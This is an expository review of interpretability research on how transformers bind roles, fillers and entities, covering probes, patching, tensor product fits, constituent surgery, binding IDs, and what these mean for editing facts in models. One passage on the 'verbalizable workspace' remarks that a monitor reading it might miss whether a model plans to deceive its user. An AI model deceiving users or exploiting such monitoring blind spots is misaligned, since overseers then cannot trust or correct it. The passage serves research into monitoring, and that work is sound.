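# Variable binding and shared entity representations in transformers, and what they mean for editing facts, beliefs and values

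## What it would mean for facts about an entity to share a slot

Variable binding is keeping track of what goes with what, such as which colour belongs to which shape or which country belongs to which person. Any system that reasons about more than one thing at a time has to do it. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have long studied how brains and neural networks manage it, and the same question now arises for the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Developers want to correct single facts in a trained model, and some hope to change a model's beliefs or values in similar ways. How far such a change reaches, and what else it disturbs, depends on how the model links its facts.

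*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a fictional woman named Lena Hart. Engineers fine-tune a model, continuing its training on a small amount of new text that says she is now a citizen of Japan. When asked which country she is a citizen of, the model answers Japan. But when someone asks for her country's head of state without naming Japan, the model still answers with her former country's leader. This failure is common, and on real questions of this kind, plain fine-tuning gave the right answer about three times in ten.

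The question about the head of state is a two-hop question, meaning that it needs two facts in sequence and doesn't name the item that links them. Researchers call that item, here Japan, the bridge entity. A person who had taken in the news would be unlikely to make this mistake. The reason may be that the person has a single mental entry for Lena Hart, with a slot for her country, and the model lacks such an entry. But "slot" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

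### The machinery

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads from it and adds something back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a normalisation step, the stream after layer ℓ is

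h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Attention moves information between positions: at each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings over a weighted mix of what it finds there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which detects some pattern in the stream and, when the pattern is there, adds a vector of its own. Attention mostly routes and combines, while MLP layers often do the work of retrieving factual knowledge. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

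Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless another addition cancels it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory, with attention heads that write to some of its subspaces and read from others. A transformer therefore has parts that could form slots, but it takes experiments to find out whether training builds them.

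Researchers usually write a fact as a triple. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses an entity, a relation and an object, so the new fact is (Lena Hart, citizen of, Japan). A role is a position in such a structure, for example subject, object or country of citizenship, and a filler is the item in that position. Binding means representing which filler belongs to which role, or which attribute belongs to which entity.

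A model can get a fact from its prompt or from its weights. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to pair Alice with Paris and Bob with Bangkok. The model's weights do not change while it reads, so the pairing must be in its activations, the vectors it computes afresh for each text. This is called in-context binding. After fine-tuning, Lena Hart's citizenship is a stored fact, which is in the weights and need not appear in the prompt. A model could be good at using one kind of fact and bad at using the other.

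Researchers in this field rely mainly on two tools. One is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. For example, researchers might train a probe to predict each person's country from the vector at the token "Hart" and at the corresponding token for many other people. If the probe works on people outside its training set, the information is present at that position. The model may not use that information, though, and Barez and colleagues list "the model uses this" among the claims that a probe alone cannot support.

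Patching is the test for use. The researcher runs the model on one text, saves an activation, runs the model on another text, and puts the saved activation in place of the one that the model computed there. The rest of the computation then proceeds as normal. With M as some score of the output, such as the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, the effect of replacing a component S on input x is

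s_S(x) = M(original run) − M(run with S replaced).

If the answer moves towards what the source text would have produced, the model was using whatever sits in that place.

How well a probe can read information from an activation doesn't reliably show whether the model uses it there. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count shapes in simple images. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count from the position of a single shape with more than 90% accuracy, but patching that position changed nothing. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but moving a shape's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image flipped the model's answer from 1 to 2. This was one small model on synthetic images, so it doesn't tell us how common such mismatches are in language models. But it does mean that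 finding "Japan" somewhere in the stream with a probe tells us very little about the head-of-state question. Patching can also miss information that the model uses, because models often carry the same information along several paths, as Barez and colleagues point out. If a patch leaves the answer unchanged, the information may have reached the output by another path.

### Three things "shared slot" can mean

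In one sense, sharing a slot means that the model uses the same code for a role whatever fills it. The code that marks Japan as Lena Hart's country of citizenship would then also mark Peru as someone else's. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the sentence "cats chase dogs" to contrast networks with and without systematic binding. A network with systematic binding combines a code for the subject role with a code for cats, and a code for the object role with a code for dogs (tensor products are the classic way to write such combinations). A network without it might store cats-as-subject as one indivisible unit that may have nothing in common with dogs-as-subject. A network that has codes for both the role and the filler can combine them to represent a pair that was missing from training, whereas a network of indivisible units has no such parts to combine.

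*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gives evidence of something like this for facts stated in a prompt. It reports that a question moves the model's internal state to an address that is the same across contexts, and that the context supplies the content found there. The addresses follow order of mention, so the role is something like "the fact stated second" rather than "country of citizenship".

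Another meaning is a shared filler code, in which the model represents an item the same way whatever role it occupies. Japan is the object of (Lena Hart, citizen of, Japan) and the subject of any fact about Japan's head of state. The model can chain the two facts only if the first lookup outputs a representation of Japan that the second can use as input.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that transformers often lack such a shared slot. The reversal curse is the finding that a model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" does badly when asked who Mary Stone's husband is. They conjecture that a model represents an entity in its lower layers when reading it as a subject and in its upper layers when about to output it as an object, and that it does not learn to make the two representations match. Its knowledge of Mary Stone would then be split between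 them.

They also trained standard transformers on triples in which each entity had its own learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. These models did learn to reverse facts. Their best mean reciprocal rank on reversals held out from training was between 0.81 and 0.975, depending on the number of layers and entities (1 would mean that the correct answer always came first). So the architecture can reverse a fact when each entity has a single vector from the start. This is less direct evidence about what goes wrong in deployed language models, which all have to build their representations of entities from names.

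The remaining meaning is a shared entity record, in which many facts about an entity pass through one representation of it. The model would form the same Lena Hart vector whether asked about her citizenship, birthplace or employer, and then read the requested attribute from that vector. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single points of access to a model's facts about an entity. They found individual neurons in early layers whose suppression removes much of a model's recall about one well-known entity and barely affects its recall about others. The effect was clear in one model and weaker in the other six.

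A model can have any of these without the others. For example, a model that tags people in a prompt as "first mentioned" and "second mentioned" has a shared role code, which it can apply even to names it has never seen. It stores nothing about those names, so it can have no record for them. Similarly, a model with perfectly consistent filler codes that keeps only an unordered bag of the items in a sentence cannot distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

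The case that matters most for the running example is a model with an entity record but no shared filler code. It would answer every direct question about Lena Hart from one vector. But its citizenship entry would contain the word "Japan" in a form ready for output, not the representation the model uses to look up Japan's head of state. It would therefore answer one-hop questions correctly and fail on two-hop questions. The reverse is also possible. Japan might have the same code everywhere while the facts about Lena Hart are stored separately, with one association linking her citizenship to Japan and another linking her passport to her old country.

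### Two designs, and what an edit does to each

Consider two ways in which a model might store what it has on Lena Hart.

In the single-record design, the model has one representation of a person, with her citizenship as an entry, and it reads that entry to answer any question that depends on her citizenship. Wang and Sun mention a counterpart in theories of human memory, the hub-and-spoke model, in which different experiences of a thing connect through a central hub that stores the core concept. The design needs a shared entity record and, for two-hop questions, a shared filler code, so that the representation of Japan in her citizenship entry is the same one the model uses to find Japan's head of state.

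In the separate-associations design, the model learns many separate links, each from a way of asking a question to an answer, and has no shared entry for the entity. The answers agree with one another because the training texts did. For example, documents about a citizen of a country tend to mention that country's passport and embassy.

The two designs could give the same answer to every question before an edit, but their answers to some questions would differ afterward. An edit that works as intended changes the entry if the model uses a single record, and changes the link from the trained question to its answer if the model uses separate associations.

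| Question after the edit | Single record | Separate associations |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is Lena Hart a citizen of? | Japan | Japan |
| Which country issues her passport? | Japan | The old country |
| Who is the head of state of her country? | Japan's | The old country's |
| Where was she born? | Unchanged, if the edit altered only the citizenship entry | Unchanged |

The single record is better for a correct and precise edit, because one change reaches everything that depends on the record. But a false edit spreads the falsehood to every answer that uses it. An imprecise edit that shifts the whole representation of Lena Hart may shift her birthplace and profession along with her country.

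Storing facts as separate associations limits the damage an edit can do, but it leaves the model contradicting itself. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that still names Jill Biden as first lady after an edit makes Donald Trump the US president. To prevent this, an editor would have to find and rewrite each affected association.

Real models probably mix shared slots and separate associations. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) examined eight methods of unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, in this case about hazardous biology. The methods hurt performance on the original benchmark questions far more than on newly written questions about the same topics, as we would expect if the associations were separate. But all eight also lowered accuracy on neighbouring topics, with smaller drops for topics further from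 the target, which would not happen if the associations were truly separate.

An edited model's behaviour does not by itself show how the model stores facts. A failed two-hop question does not prove that the model lacks a record, because fine-tuning may have added a new link from the direct question to "Japan" and left an existing record unchanged. Shi argues for something close to this, because patching the model's own representation of the new country into the bridge position largely restores the second hop. Damage to other facts does not prove that those facts share a slot, either. Wang and Sun show that when two entities activate overlapping sets of neurons, a training step meant for one also changes the other, in proportion to the overlap. Editing a fact about one person could therefore damage facts about another person with a similar name, even if the two share no slot in any of the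 three senses.

### Propagation, spillover and "ripple effects"

Propagation means the changes in other answers that an edit logically requires, such as the model starting to name Japan's head of state in the two-hop question. Spillover means changes in other answers or behaviour that the edit does not call for, such as the model giving Lena Hart's birthplace as Osaka or describing her neighbour as a Japanese citizen.

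The line between them depends on the exact content of the edit. Cohen and colleagues distinguish replacing an object from adding one. If Lena Hart became Japanese and kept her old citizenship, her old country is still a correct answer, and the model should not lose it. Sometimes logic doesn't determine which facts should change. Dong and colleagues consider an edit that makes two people siblings under a rule that siblings have the same father. At least one person's father has to change, but the edit doesn't determine whose.

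The literature often uses "ripple effects" for both propagation and spillover. Cohen and colleagues introduced the term for the changes that an edit implies, and argued that editing methods produce too few of them. Four of their six tests check changes that should follow from an edit, and two check facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) treats ripple effects as side effects that editing should eliminate completely. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, also use the term for unintended changes, and separate changes to other facts about the same entity from changes to unrelated facts that are nearby in the model's hidden space. Rinberg and colleagues count any unintended change to related knowledge, and acknowledge that this departs from the original definition. *Why Does New Knowledge Create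 Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) returns to the changes an edit implies, but adds a category of "over-ripple errors". Dong and colleagues apply the term to both intended and unintended changes.

Some researchers are therefore trying to increase ripple effects while others are trying to eliminate them, though both groups may well want the same edited model. A score for ripple effects can't be interpreted without checking which group's meaning of the term it uses.

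## Role-filler binding theory and its tests on language models

A shared role code is the sense of "shared slot" with the oldest mathematical theory. Cognitive scientists developed the theory around 1990 in reply to critics who doubted that neural networks could represent structure at all. In 2026, researchers reported that large language models represent their input text in roughly the form the theory describes.

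### Why a sum of concepts is not enough

Many methods for interpreting networks assume that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept the model represents. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so the activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). The binding problem is that addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same activation, as do 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

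A network could avoid it by having a separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as "cats" as subject. With 50,000 words and ten positions, that takes 500,000 vectors. A system with one vector per word, one per position and a rule for combining them needs only 50,010.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related complaint in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system of symbols explains this easily, because both thoughts have the same parts in different places. But one could build a neural network that represents only the first thought, so the fact that a mind is a neural network doesn't explain why these abilities go together in humans. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could succeed only by implementing a symbol system, in which case the symbols would explain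 why the abilities go together.

In a 1990 article on "tensor product variable binding", Paul Smolensky described a method for encoding roles and fillers in vectors using only multiplication and addition. He did not expect the networks of the time to learn such codes from data, but he predicted that if networks ever learned to represent language, explaining how would require this kind of analysis.

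### Tensor products, with a worked example

In a tensor product representation, every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Binding a filler to a role means taking their outer product, f ⊗ r, which is a matrix. Its entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of f times the b-th number of r. The code for a whole structure is the sum over its filler-role pairs:

T = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

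To find out what fills role j, multiply T by a dual vector u_j, chosen so that r_i · u_j is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. All the other roles then drop out:

T u_j = Σ_i f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j

This is called unbinding. It is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, find the duals by inverting the matrix that has the role vectors as its columns. Exact unbinding requires at least as many dimensions as there are roles. A network with more roles than dimensions can still unbind them approximately.

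This example encodes "Ann called Bob", leaving out the verb, with the vectors Ann = (1, 0), Bob = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). Ann as subject gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Bob as object gives the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum, T, has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The dual of subject is (1, −1), because its dot product with subject is 1 and its dot product with object is 0. The dual of object is (0, 1). Multiplying T by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is Ann, and multiplying T by (0, 1) gives (0, 1), which is Bob.

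Suppose an engineer wants to change the sentence to "Ann called Ann". The right edit subtracts Bob ⊗ object and adds Ann ⊗ object. An engineer who had the wrong vector for the object role, say (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), would get the wrong matrix.

| Code | Rows of the matrix | Subject reads as | Object reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Ann | Bob |
| Ann for Bob, written with (1, 1) | (2, 1) and (0, 0) | Ann | Ann |
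| Ann for Bob, written with (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | Bob | Ann |

The faulty edit passes a test that looks only at the object, but it has also turned the subject into Bob. In general, writing with a role vector r′ changes what role j contains by

(f_new − f_old)(r′ · u_j)

so the edit leaves the other roles alone only if r′ has a zero product with each of their duals. Here the product of (0, 1) with the subject's dual is −1, and the subject changes from Ann to Ann − (Ann − Bob) = Bob. An imprecise role vector is therefore enough to produce spillover.

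The mistake is also easy to make, because (0, 1) is the object's dual, the correct vector for reading the object. An engineer could find it with a probe and then assume that the same direction works for both reading and writing a role. That is true if the role vectors are perpendicular and of length one, but in this example they are not.

A tensor product has two kinds of shared slot by construction. The role code is shared because the subject vector is the same whoever the subject is, and the filler code is shared because Ann has the same vector in both positions. A tensor product does not have to include a shared entity record. It could encode one, with Lena Hart's citizenship, birthplace and employer as the roles, but a model could use tensor products for the sentences it reads and store facts about people in a different way.

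### Fitting the equation to a network

Nobody designs language models to contain tensor products. To see whether training produces them anyway, R. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky use a method called DISCOVER, which asks how well a tensor product can stand in for a network's own activations. A network's activation h is a list of numbers, so they write the matrix T out as one long list, vec(T), and allow a linear map that stretches, rotates and resizes it:

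h ≈ W vec(T) + b

The researcher decides which fillers and roles each input contains. Training then finds the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the right-hand side as close as possible to the network's real activations. The researcher then replaces the real activation with the approximation and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of test inputs for which the whole output is still correct.

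McCoy and colleagues first tried this on small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They compared several guesses about the roles used by a recurrent network that reverses lists. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the approximation scored at least 99.98% in each of ten training runs. It did poorly when the role was position from the left alone, and also when every letter had the same role, which represents no structure.

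Having many parameters does not by itself explain the good fits. A scheme that defines a letter's role by its two neighbours has 729 roles, yet it fitted worse than the scheme that uses positions from both ends, which has 21. The training task matters more. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which makes input order irrelevant, even the scheme without structure fitted well.

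They then studied seven open-weight language models: Gemma-3-27B, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20B, Pythia-12B, Qwen3-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B. A transformer has no single vector for a sentence, so they used the vector at the final full stop, where information about the whole sentence can collect. For each model, they trained a second network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave that network the approximation in place of the vector. On sentences like "The spy helped the poet", with the roles subject, verb and object, the network reconstructed every sentence correctly.

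On sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on a word's position from both ends, such as "second word from the left and fourth from the right", worked much better than grammatical roles. This suggests that these models keep word order more than syntax at the full stop. These positional roles are still a shared role code.

This experiment also can't show that a language model uses the structure, because a newly trained network read the vectors. McCoy and colleagues addressed this in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by replacing the model's own vectors and having the model produce the answer. They replaced the vectors at every layer, for every token from the first one that varied between prompts onward. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a short Python program returns, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence. With the best role scheme, the model's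 accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on all six.

In that scheme, the vector at each token contains that token and all the tokens before it. Each role combines the position of the earlier word with the position of the current one. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contains "spy" with the role "subject noun, stored at the object noun". Schemes in which each token represented only itself did worse. The model therefore stores a copy of each word at every later token, each with its own role vector.

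### Editing one part of the structure

If the whole is a sum of parts, one should be able to change a single part. Soulos and colleagues introduced a way to do so in 2020 and called it constituent surgery:

h′ = h − W vec(f_old ⊗ r) + W vec(f_new ⊗ r)

The researchers calculate the change from the fitted equation, whereas patching takes it from another run of the model. To turn the spy into an astronaut, they make this subtraction and addition at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop, using the role vector for each position. They can also move a word to another place by keeping the filler and changing its role.

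In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on 100 examples each. On average, 90.3% of the edits made the model answer as if the input itself had changed in the intended way. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Changing which variable a Python function received worked 96% of the time, and moving a letter from one list to another worked 95% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time, but moving a prepositional phrase the same way, which involves several words, worked 89.2% of the time. The scores on the sentence tasks are stronger evidence than a test of the edited word alone, because the model has to write out the whole sentence and spillover into another role would usually count as a failure.

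The researchers also repeated the edits at the target token only, leaving the copies at later tokens unchanged. Replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to represent a word's identity mostly at the word itself, while the structure is spread over many tokens. This means that swapping Japan for Peru in a model's representation of a text should be easier than changing whose country it is.

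These edits may change only word positions, regardless of grammar. To test this, the researchers paired edits that move a word between the same two positions but different grammatical roles. For example, both edits might move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but one moves it from a phrase attached to the subject into the object, while the other moves it from the object into a phrase attached to the object. If only word order mattered, the two edit vectors would be interchangeable.

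With prepositional phrases, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the mismatched one at most 7%. With relative clauses, some mismatched edits worked 38% to 61% of the time, although the matching ones still did much better. GPT-OSS therefore represents grammatical roles as more than word order, but some of its role vectors seem to encode both role and word order.

### Pairs left out of the fit

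A good fit does not by itself show that the network has a shared role code. If the filler and role vectors in the equation are long enough, the fitting procedure can give every filler-role pair its own vector. The equation can then closely fit even a network that stores cats-as-subject and cats-as-object as unrelated units.

McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they fitted the equation, for example all lists with C in third place, and then tested it on inputs that contained those pairs. The equation can predict the missing vectors only if the network builds them from parts that also occur elsewhere. If the network stored each pair separately, the best strategy would be to place the familiar items and guess the order of the rest, which succeeds one time in n! when there are n unfamiliar pairs. As a control, they ran the test on artificial networks whose inner structure they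 knew. The fitted equation generalised for networks that bound roles and fillers systematically and failed for those that did not.

The approximations beat the guessing baseline for all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. Many of them needed an extra penalty during fitting that pushes the equation to use fewer dimensions. For the full-stop vectors of three language models, accuracy on examples with five unfamiliar pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The penalty only prevents the equation from learning each pair separately, so needing it doesn't count against the networks. Arithmetic does look like a real exception, because even with the penalty, accuracy on two unfamiliar pairs was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. I would put more weight on the test with unfamiliar pairs than on any of the close fits.

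However, the language model had already seen the pairs that were new to the equation. Najoung Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained to turn sentences into representations of their meaning often made mistakes with a known word in a new position, such as "hedgehog" as an object when training had shown it only as a subject. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop well-organised codes only for the combinations it has seen. If so, a model could have well-organised codes for every person-country pair in its training data and still do badly on a new pair, such as Lena Hart and Japan.

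McCoy and colleagues take their results to support a middle position on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, in which networks are nearly but not quite symbol systems. One piece of evidence is that surgery works in only about 90% of cases. Another comes from a test on the full stops of grammatically varied sentences, where the reading network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from the approximations, even though it had trained only on the real ones. They think the approximation is a cleaner version of a structure that the model realises imperfectly, which seems a good explanation of this second result. The surgery figure is weaker support, since some edits may fail because the researchers' roles are slightly wrong.

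### Analogies, probes and patching from one equation

If activations have this form, several familiar findings about neural networks should follow from it. Zhang and McCoy derive each one, then check whether the derived versions work as well as the usual ones.

Take additive analogies, of which the best known is that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Suppose two sequences differ only in their second item, 1 in one and 5 in the other. When we subtract their codes, every other pair cancels, and so does b, which leaves

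W vec((f_5 − f_1) ⊗ r_second)

The same difference appears between any other two sequences that differ in this way, so the code for 2 1 7, minus the code for 3 1 0, plus the code for 3 5 0, should equal the code for 2 5 7. In small recurrent networks trained on digit sequences, this arithmetic gave the right sequence 99.2% of the time. Differences computed from the fitted equation worked as well or better, both in these networks and in larger models.

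A linear probe is a form of unbinding. A subject probe can be built without training by undoing W, multiplying by the subject's dual and comparing the result with each possible filler's vector. An object probe uses the object's dual instead. Probes built this way for the language model Qwen3-8B identified subjects, verbs and objects with at least 98% accuracy, close to that of trained probes. The gap was larger for ModernBERT, an embedding model (one that turns a text into a single vector, usually for search), where these probes identified subjects with 90% accuracy and trained probes with 99%. Zhang and McCoy also derive the features of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. Each derived feature detects one filler in one role.

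For patching, Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". For two prompts with different subjects, the equation predicts the difference between the activations, so they could calculate the activation to patch in without running the model a second time. They did this at every layer and token position in three language models. The effects of the calculated patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at over 0.999.

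The equation fits less well than these results might suggest. Zhang and McCoy measure the fit with R², the share of the variation in the activations that the equation accounts for. It was at least 0.90 for three embedding models, but only 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that the fit is worse for language models because these models aren't trained to represent a sentence in the vector at its full stop.

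Still, the sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", and only the subject, verb and object varied. The equation adds up one contribution from each, so the 26% to 36% that it misses must depend on particular combinations of words, unless the fitting fell short. An edit that swaps one filler would leave that part of the activation matching the old combination.

Zhang and McCoy's equation could fit well even if the models used a separate code for each pair of word and role. It had filler vectors of 128 or 256 numbers for 82 words, and role vectors of four numbers for three roles, which is enough to learn every pair independently. The probes do not rule out separate codes either, because the construction would also work with them. Testing on pairs left out of the fitting gives better evidence. When Zhang and McCoy kept seven nouns out of the subject position and seven others out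 of the object position, the average R² for the embedding models fell only from 0.97 on familiar pairs to 0.95 on sentences with unfamiliar ones. For language models, the better evidence comes from McCoy and colleagues' test with unfamiliar pairs.

### How much this says about stored facts

Evidence from simple probes is less consistent. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models represent who did what to whom, using sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. They varied the word order and construction so that a noun's position didn't reveal its role. When training and test sentences used the same pair of nouns, a probe at the end of the sentence identified the role with 98% to 99% accuracy. When they trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on another, accuracy fell to 28%, below chance.

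They attribute the drop below chance to their probe setup. But if the model binds roles to fillers with tensor products, we should expect poor transfer anyway. Checking whether the driver is the agent requires unbinding the agent role and comparing the result with the vector for "driver". A linear probe has fixed weights, and one trained only on doctors and teachers has no access to that vector. The poor transfer is therefore not evidence against a shared role code.

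At the noun's own token, a probe transferred to new pairs weakly but above chance, at 59% to 64%. If being the agent added the same vector to every noun, the probe should transfer almost perfectly. The weak transfer is consistent with either a code that multiplies roles and fillers or separate codes for different nouns.

The same experiments tested the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream whose directions correspond to words, which some researchers propose using to monitor models. A probe reading only the workspace identified the role 57% to 59% of the time, slightly less often than a probe reading a random part of the stream of the same size. A monitor that reads the workspace might therefore detect the same bag of concepts whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model. The workspace may still matter for binding in at least one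 model. When Dawlah and colleagues removed its most active directions at the noun in Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, while the model remained good at recalling which people the sentence mentioned. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to binding.

Researchers choose the role scheme that DISCOVER uses, and a successful fit shows only that the scheme contains enough information. If a network used positions from the left, a scheme with positions from both ends would also fit perfectly, wrongly suggesting that the network uses positions from the right too. The method also can't identify the exact form of binding, because the main rival proposals for representing structure in vectors are all special cases of the fitted equation.

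The inputs were also simple. They came from templates, and a short program could do any of the tasks. Nobody has fitted this equation to ordinary documents, which often refer to a person by different names and spread the facts about them over many pages.

The main gap for editing facts is that every edit here changed activations rather than weights. If a prompt states that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan, constituent surgery might well make a model treat her as a citizen of Peru for the rest of that prompt, but her stored citizenship would stay the same. The fitted equation also can't be used to identify which weights to edit, because it describes the vectors a network produces and not how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

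Even within a prompt, the experiments relied on grammar, list order or program syntax to supply the roles. In a prompt with one sentence about where Alice lives and another about where Bob lives, both people are grammatical subjects, so that role can't distinguish them. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models attach an abstract tag, a binding ID, to each person and to that person's city.

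## How models match entities to attributes within a prompt

### Binding IDs

On the binding ID account, when a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, it gives Alice and France one tag and Bob and Thailand another. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model finds Bob's tag, looks for the country with the same tag, and answers Bangkok. The tags would be the same in a prompt about Carol and Peru, because they don't depend on the particular people or countries.

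Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of this account, mostly in the language model LLaMA-30B. One, called factorizability, is that the activations at "France" contain nothing that affects the answer except the country and its tag. They ran the model on a prompt about other people and countries, then copied the activations at the first country in that prompt over those at "France". The model now matched Alice with the copied country, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. When they also replaced Alice's activations, the model answered correctly about the new person and had no clear preference when asked about Alice.

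The other prediction, position independence, is that the model should match items by their tags regardless of where they appear in the text. A transformer marks each token's position separately, so the researchers could make the model treat Alice's activations as if they were in Bob's position, and vice versa. The model's answers hardly changed, whereas they should have swapped if the binding depended on position.

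The most direct test edits the tags themselves. Feng and Steinhardt supposed that the activation at attribute a with tag k is a simple sum,

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where f_A(a) represents the country and b_A(k) the tag. A similar equation, with its own f_E and b_E, describes the people. Over many prompts the countries average out, so the mean activation at the second country minus the mean at the first leaves only the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags and do nothing else.

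After this swap, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 on questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 on questions about the second. With only two countries to choose from, a score near zero means the model almost always gave each person the other's country. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags restored accuracy to at least 0.97, because the tags matched again. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

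Addition ignores order, but it is enough here because each item stays at its own token. The sum at "France" contains one country and one tag, so the tag can only belong to that country. A tensor product needs multiplication because it puts the whole structure into one vector.

The same tags also work across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in prompts about three people and their countries with tags estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 0.80 with tags from a task about fruits, compared with 0.88 with the countries task's own tags and 0.33 for guessing. Tags from short biographies, where the attributes are several tokens long, gave only 0.47. Vectors between and beyond the observed tags also work, as long as the tags in a prompt are far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

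Edits to the tags worked more reliably in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model binds items in another way, so the mechanism is not universal. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a similar add-and-subtract test to study when models acquire binding IDs during training.

### Tags that count

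Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied what determines which tag an item gets. They used prompts about the contents of seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the activations of the box names in the questions and looked for the directions along which these activations varied most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction arranged the boxes in the order the prompt mentioned them.

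Moving an activation along this direction changes the model's answer. Shifting Box Z's activation by one step made the model place the stone in Box Z, and shifting it by two steps made the model place the map there. The steps are not exact, and in this example a third step gave the map again. This fits a continuous code in which a range of values counts as "third".

Order of mention matters when the model assigns tags. This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that ruled out position, because they moved activations that already had their tags. Order of mention also differs from a token's absolute position. When Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of various lengths in front of the text, which moved every box but kept the boxes in the same order, the value along the direction barely changed.

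A further control suggests that "binding ID" is too strong a name. The researchers wrote texts that mention an apple, a box, a bell and another box without saying that any of them contains another. The order codes of objects and boxes still matched almost as closely as before. So the direction mainly encodes a count of the things mentioned, and the model can use equal counts to match two things, which works well when a text introduces things in pairs.

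Models that take both images and text also use order codes. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), patching the last token of a question about three coloured squares transferred the correct square's position in earlier layers and its colour only in later ones. Most of this information came from the vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors, and was spread across the background as well as the objects. The tags that the language model adds to the objects contributed less.

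### From a tag to an answer

A tag only helps if the model can use it to find the answer. In an attention head, the current token has a query vector, and each token up to that point has a key vector. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more information the head moves from that token to the current one. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how models use this mechanism to follow a reference, a process it calls a lookback.

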